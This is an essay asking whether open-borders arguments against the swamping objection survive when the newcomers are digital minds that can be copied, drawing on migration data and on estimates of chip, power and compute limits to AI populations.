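# Do open-borders replies to the fear of swamping hold for digital minds that can be copied without limit?

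## What is the swamping objection, and why do digital minds raise it again?

Open borders is the view that people should normally be free to settle in any country without its permission. Its defenders would generally still let a state keep out terrorists, fugitives and armed invaders, but they object to excluding ordinary people who want work, safety or a life with someone they love. In *Aliens and Citizens*, the political theorist Joseph Carens (1987) started from a libertarian theory of property rights, John Rawls's theory of justice and utilitarianism, and found that all three left little room for turning such people away. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2010) relies less on theory. In *Is There a Right to Immigrate?*, he compares a government that forces a migrant back to a man who forcibly stops a hungry stranger from reaching the market to buy bread, and argues that the government needs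 a very good justification. Bryan Caplan, an economist, argues that borders trap workers in places where they produce far less than they could. Vipul Naik, a mathematician by training, has written a series of posts for the advocates' website Open Borders on how many people would move if borders were open.

In *A Radical Case for Open Borders*, Caplan and Naik (2014) propose that moving from Lahore to London should need no more permission than moving from Oklahoma to California. They admit that few people agree. In most of the forty-eight countries with World Values Survey data on the question, under 10% of respondents favored letting anyone come.

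These writers differ somewhat in what they mean by an open border. In a debate statement on Econlib (2017), Caplan described it as the freedom of all human beings to work for willing employers, rent from willing landlords and buy from willing vendors, a list that does not include voting. Carens goes further and holds that people who want to join the political community should be able to join it. The difference between residence and political membership matters a good deal when newcomers are numerous, because they can outvote existing members only if they become members themselves.

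### Crowding, culture and control

The swamping objection is that free entry would bring in so many newcomers, or bring them so fast, that they would overwhelm the host society or take political control of it. The objection is about scale, so a critic can accept that each migrant has a decent claim to come and still think that admitting a hundred million at once would ruin the country they were trying to reach. Open Borders has a page on the objection and accepts that it is serious, though it hardly applies to moderate increases in immigration.

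The swamping objection covers several fears, and an answer to one may not answer another. The simplest fear is about crowding and cost. Huemer responds to the political philosopher Brian Barry, who expected at least a billion people to move to the United States if they could, causing overcrowding, the collapse of schools and health services, environmental ruin and a steep fall in living standards. This fear does not depend on who the newcomers are. Carens himself calls the sheer size of the potential demand a realistic concern, because the numbers might overwhelm a rich country even if no migrant threatened its security or its liberal values. The economic costs measured so far are much smaller than those Barry feared. Huemer cites an estimate that immigration in the 1980s lowered native wages by 1 to 2% in the industries it affected most, and by 5% for people who had dropped out of high school.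 The objection therefore has to rest on a forecast about far larger flows.

The fear of cultural change is different because it depends on newcomers being unlike the people they join. Huemer attributes this fear to Joseph Heath, who thinks people need their culture to form values and decide how to live, and to David Miller, who thinks citizens have an interest in steering how their culture develops. A few newcomers with unfamiliar customs pose little threat to either interest, so the fear also depends on how many arrive.

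Loss of political control also requires that the newcomers can vote. One version of the objection, which Open Borders lists under "political externalities", is that immigrants will vote for harmful policies because they have not adopted the political values of their new country. An essay from the Hoover Institution gives a harder version, in which it hardly matters whether the newcomers vote wisely. Electorates always change as children grow up and adults change their minds, but citizens bring about those changes by using their own rights to form families and think for themselves. According to this version, when unwanted mass immigration replaces an electorate, citizens have not brought about the change in this way. The example given is Russia annexing Ukraine and flooding it with Russian settlers.

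Assimilation, in which newcomers adopt the host society's language, norms and political habits, might calm the fears about culture and bad voting. But it doesn't reduce crowding, because even perfectly assimilated newcomers need homes and school places.

Advocates of open borders grant that the swamping objection has some force. Huemer concedes that if opening the border would bring on Barry's disaster, the disaster would plausibly outweigh the migrants' rights. A contributor to Open Borders thought that American politics could absorb 150 to 200 million immigrants over a couple of decades, but not a billion. A good part of the case for open borders therefore rests on a belief about what humans would do if nobody stopped them, and that belief may not hold for digital minds.

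### Minds that run on hardware

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose interests matter for its own sake. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, one of the main papers on living alongside such minds, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2020) consider machines that have conscious experiences and desires and can reason and decide for themselves. They note, though, that on some accounts a being can matter morally without being conscious. A digital mind might be a whole brain emulation, which is a detailed simulation of a human brain, or a mind that engineers designed from scratch. Some digital minds could differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's.

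Copying a digital mind would be, in outline, ordinary computing. At any moment the mind has a stored state, a complete record of whatever makes it the mind it is, including its memories and dispositions. If that record is loaded onto a second machine and run, there are two instances, which then have different experiences and may become less alike. Each new running instance is a copy, and all the copies that descend from one original mind form its lineage. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. The answer affects how many newcomers there are, though the longer two instances run separately, the harder it becomes to treat them as one person.

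The ease of copying is also why Shulman and Bostrom think such minds could come to outnumber humans. Given the hardware, making an exact duplicate takes little time. Manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn enough to pay for it, and the price of computation has fallen enormously over the decades. Humans reproduce more slowly, because pregnancy takes nine months and a baby must then grow up, while a copy starts out fully grown. So even if people could at first afford only a few digital minds of a given ability, Shulman and Bostrom expect that the number could soon grow exponentially, or faster, until some other constraint stopped it. Population changes that take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one human lifetime.

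If the number of digital minds grows exponentially, starting with only a few gives very little protection against swamping. Suppose there are a thousand digital minds and their number doubles every month. After twenty-three months there are about 8.4 billion, roughly as many as there are people. Starting with a single mind would add only ten months. The monthly doubling is purely an assumption, and chips, power and demand might not keep pace with it.

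Low energy needs would have the same effect. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life, for the same energy.

Two of the fears about migrants reappear in their paper. The first is about cost. Competition among copies could push wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a human can live on, and a basic income paid equally to everyone, including copies, would shrink below human subsistence. The second is about political control. Under ordinary democratic principles, an enormous digital supermajority would hold political power, including power over taxes, transfers and property law.

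Nobody has established that any present AI system has moral status, meaning that its interests count in their own right. In 2020, Shulman and Bostrom allowed only that digital minds might already exist "to a very limited extent". In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman write that some digital minds might be sentient or have other grounds for moral or political status, and they warn against simply applying current human norms to beings so different. The essay *Why digital minds could be a big deal* calls the issue philosophically vexed and predicts that the public is unlikely to reach a consensus on it. The question here is therefore what would follow for the case for open borders if digital minds with moral status existed and had claims like ours. Even a reader who doubts that any machine will ever have interests can take this question seriously,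 because answering it shows how much of that case depends on migrants being human.

### Copies as newcomers

In *AI: Artificial Immigrants*, AI Impacts blogger Katja Grace (2026) describes advanced AI as the kind of immigration conservatives dread, in which a mass of new agents who do not clearly share local values work cheaply, undercut local wages and end up controlling the economy, politics and culture. Grace thinks this description fits future AI whether or not it fits foreigners, and that AI is the worse case because its values may be more alien, its labour cheaper and its numbers larger.

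This comparison of fears does not require the newcomers to matter morally. Grace suspects that AI systems probably are not conscious. If they have no interests, nobody wrongs them by declining to make them, and a defender of open borders has no claim of theirs to defend. The difficulty arises only when the newcomers could both swamp the host population and have a claim to be there.

The fear has also become a political slogan. In September 2026, Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’* reported that Joe Allen, an ally of Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, had called data centers incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" during a debate in Dallas. His remarks were about as hostile to Muslim immigrants as to machines. He applied the fear of migrants to AI without addressing any of the replies that advocates of migration have made.

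Those advocates were writing about human beings who move between countries. They had some links to people who think about advanced AI. When Caplan and Naik wrote their chapter, Naik was doing contract research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and the acknowledgements thank Carl Shulman for suggestions. But applying their argument to copies is an inference, and they are not responsible for the result.

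In this comparison, the newcomers are copies and the host population is the humans who already exist. Entry has two parts. Someone creates the copy by running it, and a society admits it to membership, with whatever rights to work, own property, draw benefits and vote that membership brings. A government could allow creation but refuse membership, or grant every digital mind full membership but strictly limit how many anyone may create. Shulman and Bostrom make the same distinction, asking how to view the prospect of creating such beings and then how to respond if they are already here. They say that favouring humans over digital minds of equal standing would resemble how states now spend more on their own citizens than on poorer and equally worthy people abroad, but they caution that it might also resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

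Digital copies differ from migrants in that a copy does not exist before it arrives. Huemer's case against borders depends on a victim, the hungry man who cannot get to the market and goes home to starve. If nobody makes the copy, there is no victim. Some moral views build on this difference, and Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for them: "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." But once a copy is running, it has interests of its own, and shutting it out of society is then something done to an existing individual, as it is with a migrant.

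Migrants also leave one society for another, while copies add to the world's total. Grace (2026) points out in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* that the number of agents in a particular place has sometimes changed fast, to great public concern, but the number in the whole world could not, because human procreation was the only way to make more of them. AI removes that constraint. Migrants to a country can never outnumber the people living everywhere else, but copies aren't drawn from an existing population, so their number has no such limit. A country that comes to regret its immigration policy also has neighbours that chose differently, but humanity as a whole would have no such neighbours if it came to regret its policy on copying.

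Copying also blurs the Hoover Institution essay's contrast between births and immigration. A copy comes into being inside the society, as a child does, but it is fully grown from the start, and there may be millions like it. Whether it is more like a child or an immigrant may depend on whether a resident digital mind ordered it, exercising something like a right to have descendants, or a company ordered it as staff.

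### Three replies and a test

Advocates of open borders have three main replies to the fear of swamping. The first is that the number of migrants is limited. Carens, following the political theorist Michael Walzer, observes that most people do not love to move, and Huemer adds that family ties, attachment to a birthplace and inertia help keep people where they are. The second is that migrants come gradually. Caplan and Naik expect migration to start small and grow as settled migrants make it easier for others to follow, a pattern called diaspora dynamics. The third is that newcomers assimilate. Caplan and Naik think that hundreds of millions of people have begun to assimilate before leaving home, because they are fluent in English and watch a lot of American television and films.

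To test each reply, we can ask which fact about human beings it depends on and whether that fact is true of digital minds. The reply that numbers are limited depends on every migrant already existing and having a home to give up. The reply that migrants arrive gradually depends on people hearing about a distant country from those who went before, and needing housing, jobs and company when they get there. The reply that newcomers assimilate depends on their having minds enough like their hosts' to pick up local habits, and some wish to do so.

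A reply could fail this test even if its conclusion is true for some other reason. For example, copies might stay few because electricity is scarce, even if none were reluctant to leave home. The reassurance would then depend on the shortage rather than on anything Carens or Huemer observed about people, and would end when the shortage did.

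## How many people would migrate, and how fast?

No rich country has had borders open to the whole world for about a century, so any prediction of the result is an extrapolation. Advocates of open borders disagree about the scale and speed of migration almost as much with each other as with their critics. Naik, writing on Open Borders, thought that "millions more" could mean anything from five million extra migrants over two decades to a hundred million within three years, and some economic models imply billions.

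### Wishes and plans

Estimates usually start from a Gallup poll. Almost every year, Gallup asks adults around the world whether, ideally and given the opportunity, they would like to move permanently to another country or stay where they are. It asks those who would like to move which country they would choose, then scales the answers up to the whole adult population. When Caplan and Naik made their case in 2014, these polls showed that over 600 million adults, 14% of the world's total, wanted to move permanently. More than 100 million of them named the United States as their first choice.

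*Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low*, by Ray and Pugliese, reports that 15% of adults wanted to move permanently to another country in 2025, or about 900 million people worldwide. The estimate is based on interviews with over 144,000 adults in 140 countries. The share was slightly higher from 2021 to 2024, at a record 16%. About 134 million people now name the United States as their first choice, or 15% of would-be migrants, down from 24% in 2007 to 2009. These figures are the best evidence for the reply that the number of migrants would be limited, because about 85% of adults do not say they want to move, even though the question leaves out visas, fares and the difficulty of finding a job.

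Gallup also calculates how much each country's adult population would change if everyone who wanted to migrate did. It takes the number of adults who would like to move in, subtracts the number who would like to move out, and divides by the adult population. In *Migration Could Triple Populations in Some Wealthy Nations*, Esipova and Ray give the example of Switzerland, which had 6 million adults around 2010. Some 10 million foreigners wanted to move there and 800,000 Swiss wanted to leave, so the adult population would have grown by about 150%. For the United States, Caplan and Naik put the gain at 60%. Gallup later put it at 46%, and the newest estimate, from Ray and Pugliese in *How Migration Could Reshape Populations and Labor Forces*, is 37%.

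These wishes probably overstate how many people would move. A report for the European Commission points out that people need both the means and a concrete opportunity before they can act on a wish to migrate. Open Borders lists a Gallup survey from around 2010 that found 630 million adults who wanted to migrate, and another that found nearly 50 million who were planning to do so soon, or about one-thirteenth as many. Borders must explain part of that gap, since few people plan a move that the law forbids, so we can't conclude that only one in thirteen of those who want to migrate would go if the law changed. But some of the wishes do seem unlikely to lead to a move. In 2025, 40% of American women under 45 told Gallup that they would like to leave the country permanently, up from 10% in 2014.

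Gallup's figures may also be too low. Gallup asks people for only their first choice of country, so its figure for Switzerland estimates how many would move there if every country opened its borders. If Switzerland alone did so, it might also attract people who would have preferred Canada. Nathan Smith, an Open Borders contributor, objects that polls only measure who wants to leave now. People who don't want to move today might change their minds once their relatives had left.

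Smith changed his mind about the numbers after studying economic models, especially his own. He had built it because he found the forecast implied by the economist John Kennan's model implausible. Kennan assumes that if workers could earn X times as much abroad, a fraction 1/X of them will stay at home. Puerto Rico roughly fits this rule, with wages about two-thirds of the American level and about two-thirds of adults staying, although Smith notes that the formula has no theoretical basis. According to the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2014), X is between 2 and 10 for the countries where most people live, so between half and nine-tenths of their workers would leave, billions in total. Counting families and the countries Kennan left out, Smith estimated on Open Borders that the model implies more than three billion migrants.

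A rule that fits one island may not apply to the whole world, but open-borders advocates can't easily dismiss such models, because much of their economic case comes from similar ones. Caplan and Naik cite estimates that free migration would raise world output by 67% to 147%, and Smith says such gains depend on billions of people moving. If only the people who told Gallup they planned to move did so, there would be little danger of swamping, but world output would also come nowhere near doubling.

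### Rents, wages and the next migrant

Many advocates of open borders doubt that migration needs a legal limit, because they expect it to slow on its own. On Econlib (2011), the economist David Henderson imagined the United States admitting anyone without a criminal record or a dangerous contagious disease. He could picture 300 million people arriving within a couple of years, roughly doubling the population. His fellow economist Caplan replied in Bet On It's *Reply to David on Immigration* that he could picture it too, but that rising rents and falling wages for low-skilled workers would probably keep the rate more modest.

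Rising rents and falling wages can discourage people who have not yet moved. The first arrivals need homes, and because builders take months or years to add them, landlords can charge more. The arrivals also look for work, mostly unskilled, and employers with more applicants can offer less. Someone in Lagos or Lahore who is thinking about following them compares what would be left of an American wage after rent with what they have now. Each earlier arrival makes moving a little less attractive. Those with the least to gain, or the most to leave behind, drop out first, and eventually the next person would gain nothing by coming. Immigration then stops growing without officials turning anyone away. It can start growing again when builders catch up and rents fall, so in the ideal case people arrive about as fast as the country can house and employ them.

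Caplan's example is New York City. Every American is free to live there, but most don't because rents are high and real wages are low. In a second post on Econlib (2011), Henderson replied that Americans have been free to move to New York for a long time, so the people who would gain by living there have already gone. That seems right. New York shows that prices can keep a system of free movement in balance, but we can't use it to estimate how many people would have to move before the United States and Nigeria were in balance.

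Some of Caplan and Naik's own figures suggest that many people might migrate. They report that an unskilled worker who moves to the United States earns about 150% more if he comes from Mexico, and over 1,000% more if he comes from Nigeria. If pay were all that mattered, American wages for such jobs would have to fall by 60% before the Mexican had no reason to come, and by more than 90% before the Nigerian had none. Rent, the cost of moving and reluctance to leave home would stop many people much earlier. But to show that immigration is harmless, Caplan and Naik also cite a literature survey in which a rise of ten percentage points in the immigrant share of the workforce lowers native wages by only 1%. Advocates rarely discuss the tension this creates, which is that if immigration has so little effect on wages, falling wages will do little to slow it.

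That leaves rents as the main check on migration, and the evidence on them is mixed. A book summarised on Open Borders examines three cities that suddenly took in large numbers of people: Miami in 1980, when Cubans arrived by boat, Marseille in 1962, when refugees came from Algeria, and Dublin after 2004, when Poles and other new EU citizens could move there freely. The inflows had no statistically significant effect on native employment in any of the three. Rents in the ordinary housing market rose significantly only in Marseille, while in Miami people lived in more crowded homes. Crowding makes high rents less of a deterrent, because four workers who share a room can pay a rent that one could not. Smith's model allows for rich countries becoming less productive as immigrants arrive, and he still found that billions would want to come.

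Henderson thought that the nineteenth century was a poor guide too. One of his readers had pointed out that annual American immigration never exceeded 1.4% of the population, a peak reached between 1847 and 1854 under something close to open borders. Henderson answered that travel is now much cheaper and that the wage gap rewarding migrants is several times larger. He sketched how 150 million people a year might come, nearly half of them from Africa, a third from Asia and most of the rest from Latin America. Another reader reasonably asked what transport could carry that many people.

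### Why migration starts slowly

In Open Borders' *Factors constraining migration in the short run following significant migration liberalization*, Naik asked other advocates what would hold migration back in the first years after a border opened, and ranked their answers. The ranking reflects their opinions, and he did not test it against data. Transport came last. Long-term migrants account for at most a tenth of international travel, so if fares rose, some tourists would stay home and free up seats, and cheap passenger ships might return.

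Jobs ranked first among the limits on how fast people could migrate. A factory has to be built before it can hire, and even a cleaning firm first needs a manager and some customers. Friends and contacts in the new country ranked second. Bureaucracy was third, since a government would need more consulates and more staff for criminal checks, and housing was fourth, since permits often take as long as the building work. Poor migrants would also have to borrow the fare, while better-off ones would have to sell a house or give notice at work. Roads and utilities ranked near the bottom.

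Most of these obstacles only delay migration. A shortage of consulates might hold people up for months or a few years, and then they would come. But a lack of friends and contacts can keep migration low for decades, so the reply that people would arrive gradually depends mostly on this obstacle.

Diaspora dynamics is the idea that migration starts slowly and grows as earlier migrants make it easier for others to follow. Open-borders advocates took it from one of their critics, the economist Paul Collier. Few people want to be the first from their town to settle in a country where nobody speaks their language. The few who go write home that they are doing well. A second group follows and finds a small community, and a third finds shops, churches and employers who speak its language. Caplan and Naik illustrate this with Puerto Rico. The United States opened its border with the island in 1904,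 but net emigration from 1900 to 1910 was only two thousand people. Emigration continued for decades, and by 2000 more Puerto Ricans lived in the United States than in Puerto Rico.

Collier finds this pattern alarming. As Caplan reports on Econlib, Collier's book *Exodus* treats the influences on migration as multiplying one another. In the simplest form, M = k × G × D, where M is the number of people who move in a year, G is the income gap between the two countries, D is the size of the diaspora and k is a constant. (Collier also includes the level of income in the sending country, presumably because the very poor cannot pay for the journey.) A wide gap with a tiny diaspora produces little migration. But every migrant adds to the diaspora, which raises the next year's migration and so enlarges the diaspora again. Migration keeps accelerating unless something shrinks the diaspora as fast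 as newcomers enlarge it, and Collier warns that there may be no equilibrium.

Caplan accepts the model but draws the opposite conclusion. If people responded to income gaps alone, he writes, any country that opened its borders would quickly face hundreds of millions of arrivals, with shantytowns, begging and poor sanitation in the short run. Because migration also depends on diasporas, it takes decades instead, and businesses have time to prepare for their new workers and customers. He does not mind if most of Sudan's population eventually moves.

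Both men can be right about the model, because a flow that starts slowly need not stay slow. Suppose that every hundred settled migrants attract ten more each year and that nobody goes home. A diaspora of 10,000 then takes a little over seventy years to reach ten million, and about half of those ten million arrive in the last seven years. Groups that already have a large diaspora would skip the slow beginning. In 2010, 29% of foreign-born Americans came from Mexico, so Caplan and Naik expect a swift and large increase in Mexican immigration. Only 4% came from Africa, and they think African migration would start very low and end up very high.

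Puerto Rico therefore supports the claim that people come gradually but weakens the claim that few will come. Smith thinks it may be a better guide to open borders than Europe is. The island isn't especially poor, with output per person about half the American level, yet about 60% of people of Puerto Rican descent now live on the mainland. Caplan and Naik think open borders could easily double the American population within decades, so their answer to the fear of swamping depends much more on the pace of arrival than on the final number.

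### What happened in Europe

The European Union has come closer than anywhere else to testing open borders. Nineteen countries joined between 1981 and 2013, and the older members gradually gave the newcomers' citizens the right to live and work anywhere in the union. *Opening the floodgates?* (de Haas, Vezzoli and Villares-Varela, 2019) uses yearly flows reported by 34 countries to compare migration in both directions before and after each group joined. It finds that, with some exceptions, opening the borders led to more coming and going rather than a lasting rise in migration within Europe. Migration did surge in some cases, especially where the income gap was large, but the surges tended to be temporary, and migration then settled at a lower level.

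Their explanation is that a closed border also keeps people in. A Polish builder who can return to London whenever he likes can go home when work runs out, while a Moroccan who might never get another visa has reason to stay and send for his family. Mathias Czaika and Hein de Haas measured this effect in an earlier study of 38 countries from 1970 to 2010. Visa requirements reduced arrivals by 67% on average, but reduced departures among the same groups by 88%. When governments dropped a visa requirement, arrivals rose quickly for one to three years, stayed unusually high for several more and then fell considerably. Vezzoli found something similar in three neighbouring territories in South America. Large numbers of people left Guyana and Suriname around independence, which ended their free access to Britain and the Netherlands, and they stayed away. Most people in French Guiana, who remain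 free to move to France, have never left permanently.

This is probably the advocates' best evidence, and it concerns lasting settlement, which matters more to a worried host country than the number of people who pass through. Some of the recorded surges may consist of people who were already there illegally and registered once it was safe, which would make the real surges smaller. But Britain, which received far more Poles than anybody had expected, is missing from some of the analysis because its statistics do not break the flows down by country of origin. Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened their labour markets in 2004, while most of the older EU members kept their restrictions for years, and this may have concentrated the flow on the countries that opened early.

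The analysis also stops around 2010, before Germany and Austria fully opened to workers from Poland and its neighbours in 2011, and before Germany, France and Britain fully opened to Romanians and Bulgarians in 2014. In 2011 average yearly earnings were about €42,000 in Germany and €5,869 in Romania. So the test largely missed the steepest income gap in the union, which is the one most like the gap between rich and poor countries elsewhere. Smith adds that Europeans are old by world standards, that young people are more willing to move, and that EU subsidies to the poorest regions give people there a reason to stay.

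### Small countries and sudden arrivals

The economist Tyler Cowen wants much more immigration into the United States but rejects open borders. In Marginal Revolution's *The labor market effects of immigration and emigration from OECD countries* (2013), he wrote that placing 500 million or a billion poor people in the United States would most likely destroy the prosperity that had attracted them. He granted that the problem would be smaller if all rich countries opened their borders at once, which he thought unlikely. In his simplest argument, which was about size, he asked readers to consider open borders for Cyprus, Taiwan, Israel, Switzerland or Iceland, and implied that the policy would not work there.

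Gallup's figures give him some support. When Gallup first published its index, it warned that many developed countries could be overwhelmed if everybody moved where they wished. Canada's adult population would now grow by 225% and Ireland's by 138%. The number of people aged 15 to 29 would increase at least sixfold in Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland and Iceland. Even if only a third of these people came, the change would be startling for a small country.

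Naik replied in Open Borders' *What I would like from Tyler Cowen* that Cowen had given no source or time frame for his figure of a billion migrants. He added that Switzerland already belongs to Europe's free movement area and has survived. This is a fair reply about migration from Switzerland's neighbours, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if Switzerland opened its border to India.

Israel is the more interesting case on Cowen's list because it has had a sudden influx. Its Law of Return gives every Jew the right to settle there, and many did when the Soviet Union began to fall apart. Israel had 4.6 million people in 1989, and between 1990 and 1997 about 700,000 immigrants came from the former Soviet Union, roughly half of them within two years. According to Caplan and Naik, native wages seem to have fallen by about 5% at first, but by 1997 had returned to the level economists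 would have expected without the immigration.

Joel Newman, who also writes for Open Borders, gives more detail from Philippe Legrain's book *Immigrants: Your Country Needs Them*. Interest rates rose sharply and then came back down. Unemployment among native Israelis fell over the period, and by 1997 the immigrants were about as likely to have a job as the natives. Critics might say that Soviet engineers and doctors are easier to absorb than farm labourers. Newman replies that many of them had to take menial jobs, so they did not add to the supply of skilled workers. This only partly answers the objection, because an engineer in a menial job still has an engineer's education and may find better work later.

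The Soviet immigrants added about 15% to Israel's population in eight years, or just under 2% a year. Immigration alone would have to add about 2.3% a year to double the American population in thirty years. Israel is therefore a reasonable test of the pace that Caplan and Naik expect, at least for the first eight years. The economic result is encouraging, though what the newcomers did to Israel's institutions is a separate matter. We can learn almost nothing from it about Henderson's scenario, in which the population would grow by about half its original size every year. Israel also knew that the influx would end, because only people with a claim under the Law of Return could come.

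A more mathematical reply to Cowen's worry, also on Open Borders, is that immigrants would hardly ever become a majority, even if very large numbers of them came. Suppose a country of 100 million admits 5 million people a year, all aged 25, who live to about 80 and have just enough children to replace themselves. The immigrant share peaks at just under 40% and then declines. This is because after about seventy years the older immigrants are dying as fast as new ones arrive, so their number levels off at about 288 million, while their children and grandchildren grow up as natives. For immigrants to reach half the population, the country would have to admit 18 million a year.

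The calculation helps answer the fear that foreigners will take over, but it makes the fear of crowding worse, since after a century the imaginary country holds more than twelve times its original population. The result also depends heavily on whom we count as foreign. If the immigrants' children remain foreign in their outlook, they and their parents together become a majority at only 1.25 million arrivals a year.

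### The facts behind the replies

A few ordinary facts about human beings underlie all this. The pool of possible migrants is finite. Gallup's 900 million and even the three billion in Kennan's model are parts of an existing population, and once most of a country's people have moved abroad, few are left to follow. People are also attached to their homes, which is why most adults tell Gallup that they would rather stay, and why a third of Romanians or Puerto Ricans might turn down a wage that another third would eagerly accept. Moving is also expensive and lonely, most of all for the first migrants from a place.

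Finally, migration changes prices in ways that discourage more migration, and people who have not yet moved can respond by staying where they are. The calculation about majorities also depends on the facts that immigrants grow old and die and that they raise their children in the new country.

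## What would limit the number of digital minds and the speed of copying?

When a Puerto Rican moves to New York, one fewer person is left on the island who might move later. Copying a digital mind does not reduce the number of copies that can still be made, because the same stored state can produce the millionth copy as easily as the first.

Carens and Huemer also rely on people's reluctance to move, but reluctance would do much less to limit the number of digital minds. A hospital that wants a thousand nurses from Manila has to persuade a thousand people, many of whom will prefer to stay near their families. To get a thousand copies of a digital nurse, it has to persuade only one mind, and it would presumably pick one that liked the idea. If the hospital owns the stored state, it may not have to persuade anyone. Even if most digital minds were as unwilling to multiply as most people are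 to emigrate, a single willing one could be copied enough times for their number to explode.

Even so, Shulman and Bostrom do not claim that the growth would go on forever. Copying is unbounded only in the sense that nothing about digital minds themselves would stop them from far outnumbering humans. The limits come from chips, electricity, data centres, money and law, and how tight they are is an empirical question.

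### Thirty-three doublings

If none of those limits applied, digital minds would outnumber the human population of about 8.3 billion after 33 doublings starting from one mind, or about 13 starting from a million. The time this takes depends on how long each doubling lasts.

| Starting number | Doubling every month | Doubling every nine months | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mind | 2 years 9 months | about 25 years | 33 years |
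| One million minds | 13 months | about 10 years | 13 years |

These figures assume that the doubling time stays constant, no copies are deleted and a machine is always available for the next copy. The monthly and yearly rates are only illustrations, but the nine-month rate has some basis in fact. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI.

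Suppose a country admits immigrants equal to 1% of its population each year, which would be a high rate for most countries. If its residents just replace themselves and the 1% is calculated on the whole population, including earlier immigrants, the population doubles in about 70 years. A million digital minds that doubled in number every year would outnumber humanity in 13 years. In that time, the country's population would grow by about 14%.

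Exponential growth can also look harmless for a long time. If copies double every year, one mind becomes about a million after twenty years, or one for every 8,000 people. Many observers would reasonably conclude that the fear of swamping was overblown, but copies would outnumber humans thirteen years later. Migration can grow in a similar way as a diaspora attracts more migrants, but that growth has to slow as the sending country empties.

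### Chips, power and money

Chips are the most obvious limit at present. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of their fast memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the finest features onto the silicon. Production can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers. In late 2025 the slowest were probably the memory makers, and an executive at one of them, Micron, called the gap between supply and demand the worst in 25 years in the industry.

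The chips also need power. One AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven. By late 2025 AI data centres had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Nvidia's B200 chip of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, but companies are installing chips faster than efficiency is improving, so total consumption keeps rising. If the grid cannot supply the power, the chips sit in warehouses. Construction has continued so far, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

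Money may run short before chips or electricity do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and growing fourfold each year. At that rate, the company would be spending about $2.5 trillion a year by late 2029. Nobody will lend the company that much unless the machines earn most of it back. This is the condition in Shulman and Bostrom's argument that hardware can multiply as long as its output pays for it.

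Laws could bind too, because the hardware is concentrated in few hands. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A government that wanted to ration copying, whether or not it would be just to do so, would know whom to regulate. American export controls on chips suggest that such rules would leak. In its overview of chips, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity.)

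None of these limits depends on the size of the human population, and the physical ones are rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that the world's capacity to run AI models of a fixed size is growing by a factor of 3.4 each year, doubling about every seven months. *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines growth in hardware with improvements in the models and concludes that the total cognitive labour of AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans.

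### How many could run at once?

Nobody knows how much computing a digital mind would need. Researchers have made two kinds of estimate that can serve as proxies, one based on the work present AI systems do and the other on the human brain.

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) of Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. They base this on the computing power OpenAI was then using to run its models, equal to about 480,000 H100 chips. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so by this measure OpenAI was running the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 often needs more tokens than a person to do the same job. On a set of software tasks, it used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a human an hour, which reduces the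 estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, they settle on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These digital workers could do only the tasks that AI could already do.

Their calculation from the brain gives a much lower answer. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same hardware could do the computation of only about 100,000 brains, or one brain for every four to five H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was operating worldwide at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's efficiency, all of that hardware together could have run between three and four million digital minds the size of a human brain, which is about the population of Berlin.

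Estimates based on present AI systems leave room for many more digital minds. Nvidia's newest chips as of late 2025 made up about 40% of world capacity. In its study of the compute crunch, Epoch AI estimates that these chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second if they all ran one large open model. The low figure is for requests that require the model to hold a very long text in memory, and the high one is for short requests. At 35 tokens a second each, about the slowest speed that users find acceptable, this is enough for between 14 million and 570 million simultaneous streams of text. If digital minds had long memories, the number would presumably be closer to the low figure.

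A test of AI agents gives a similar result. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of agents fixing software, adding agents until the system becomes too slow. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system ran 57.5 agents per chip and 61,400 per megawatt at the slowest speed tested, while the previous generation ran 1.4 per chip and 2,600 per megawatt. At the newer rate, 8.3 billion agents would need about 144 million chips and 135 gigawatts. That figure covers only the power the chips draw, so cooling and the rest of the building would add to it. Still, 135 gigawatts is only several times what AI data centres could draw in late 2025.

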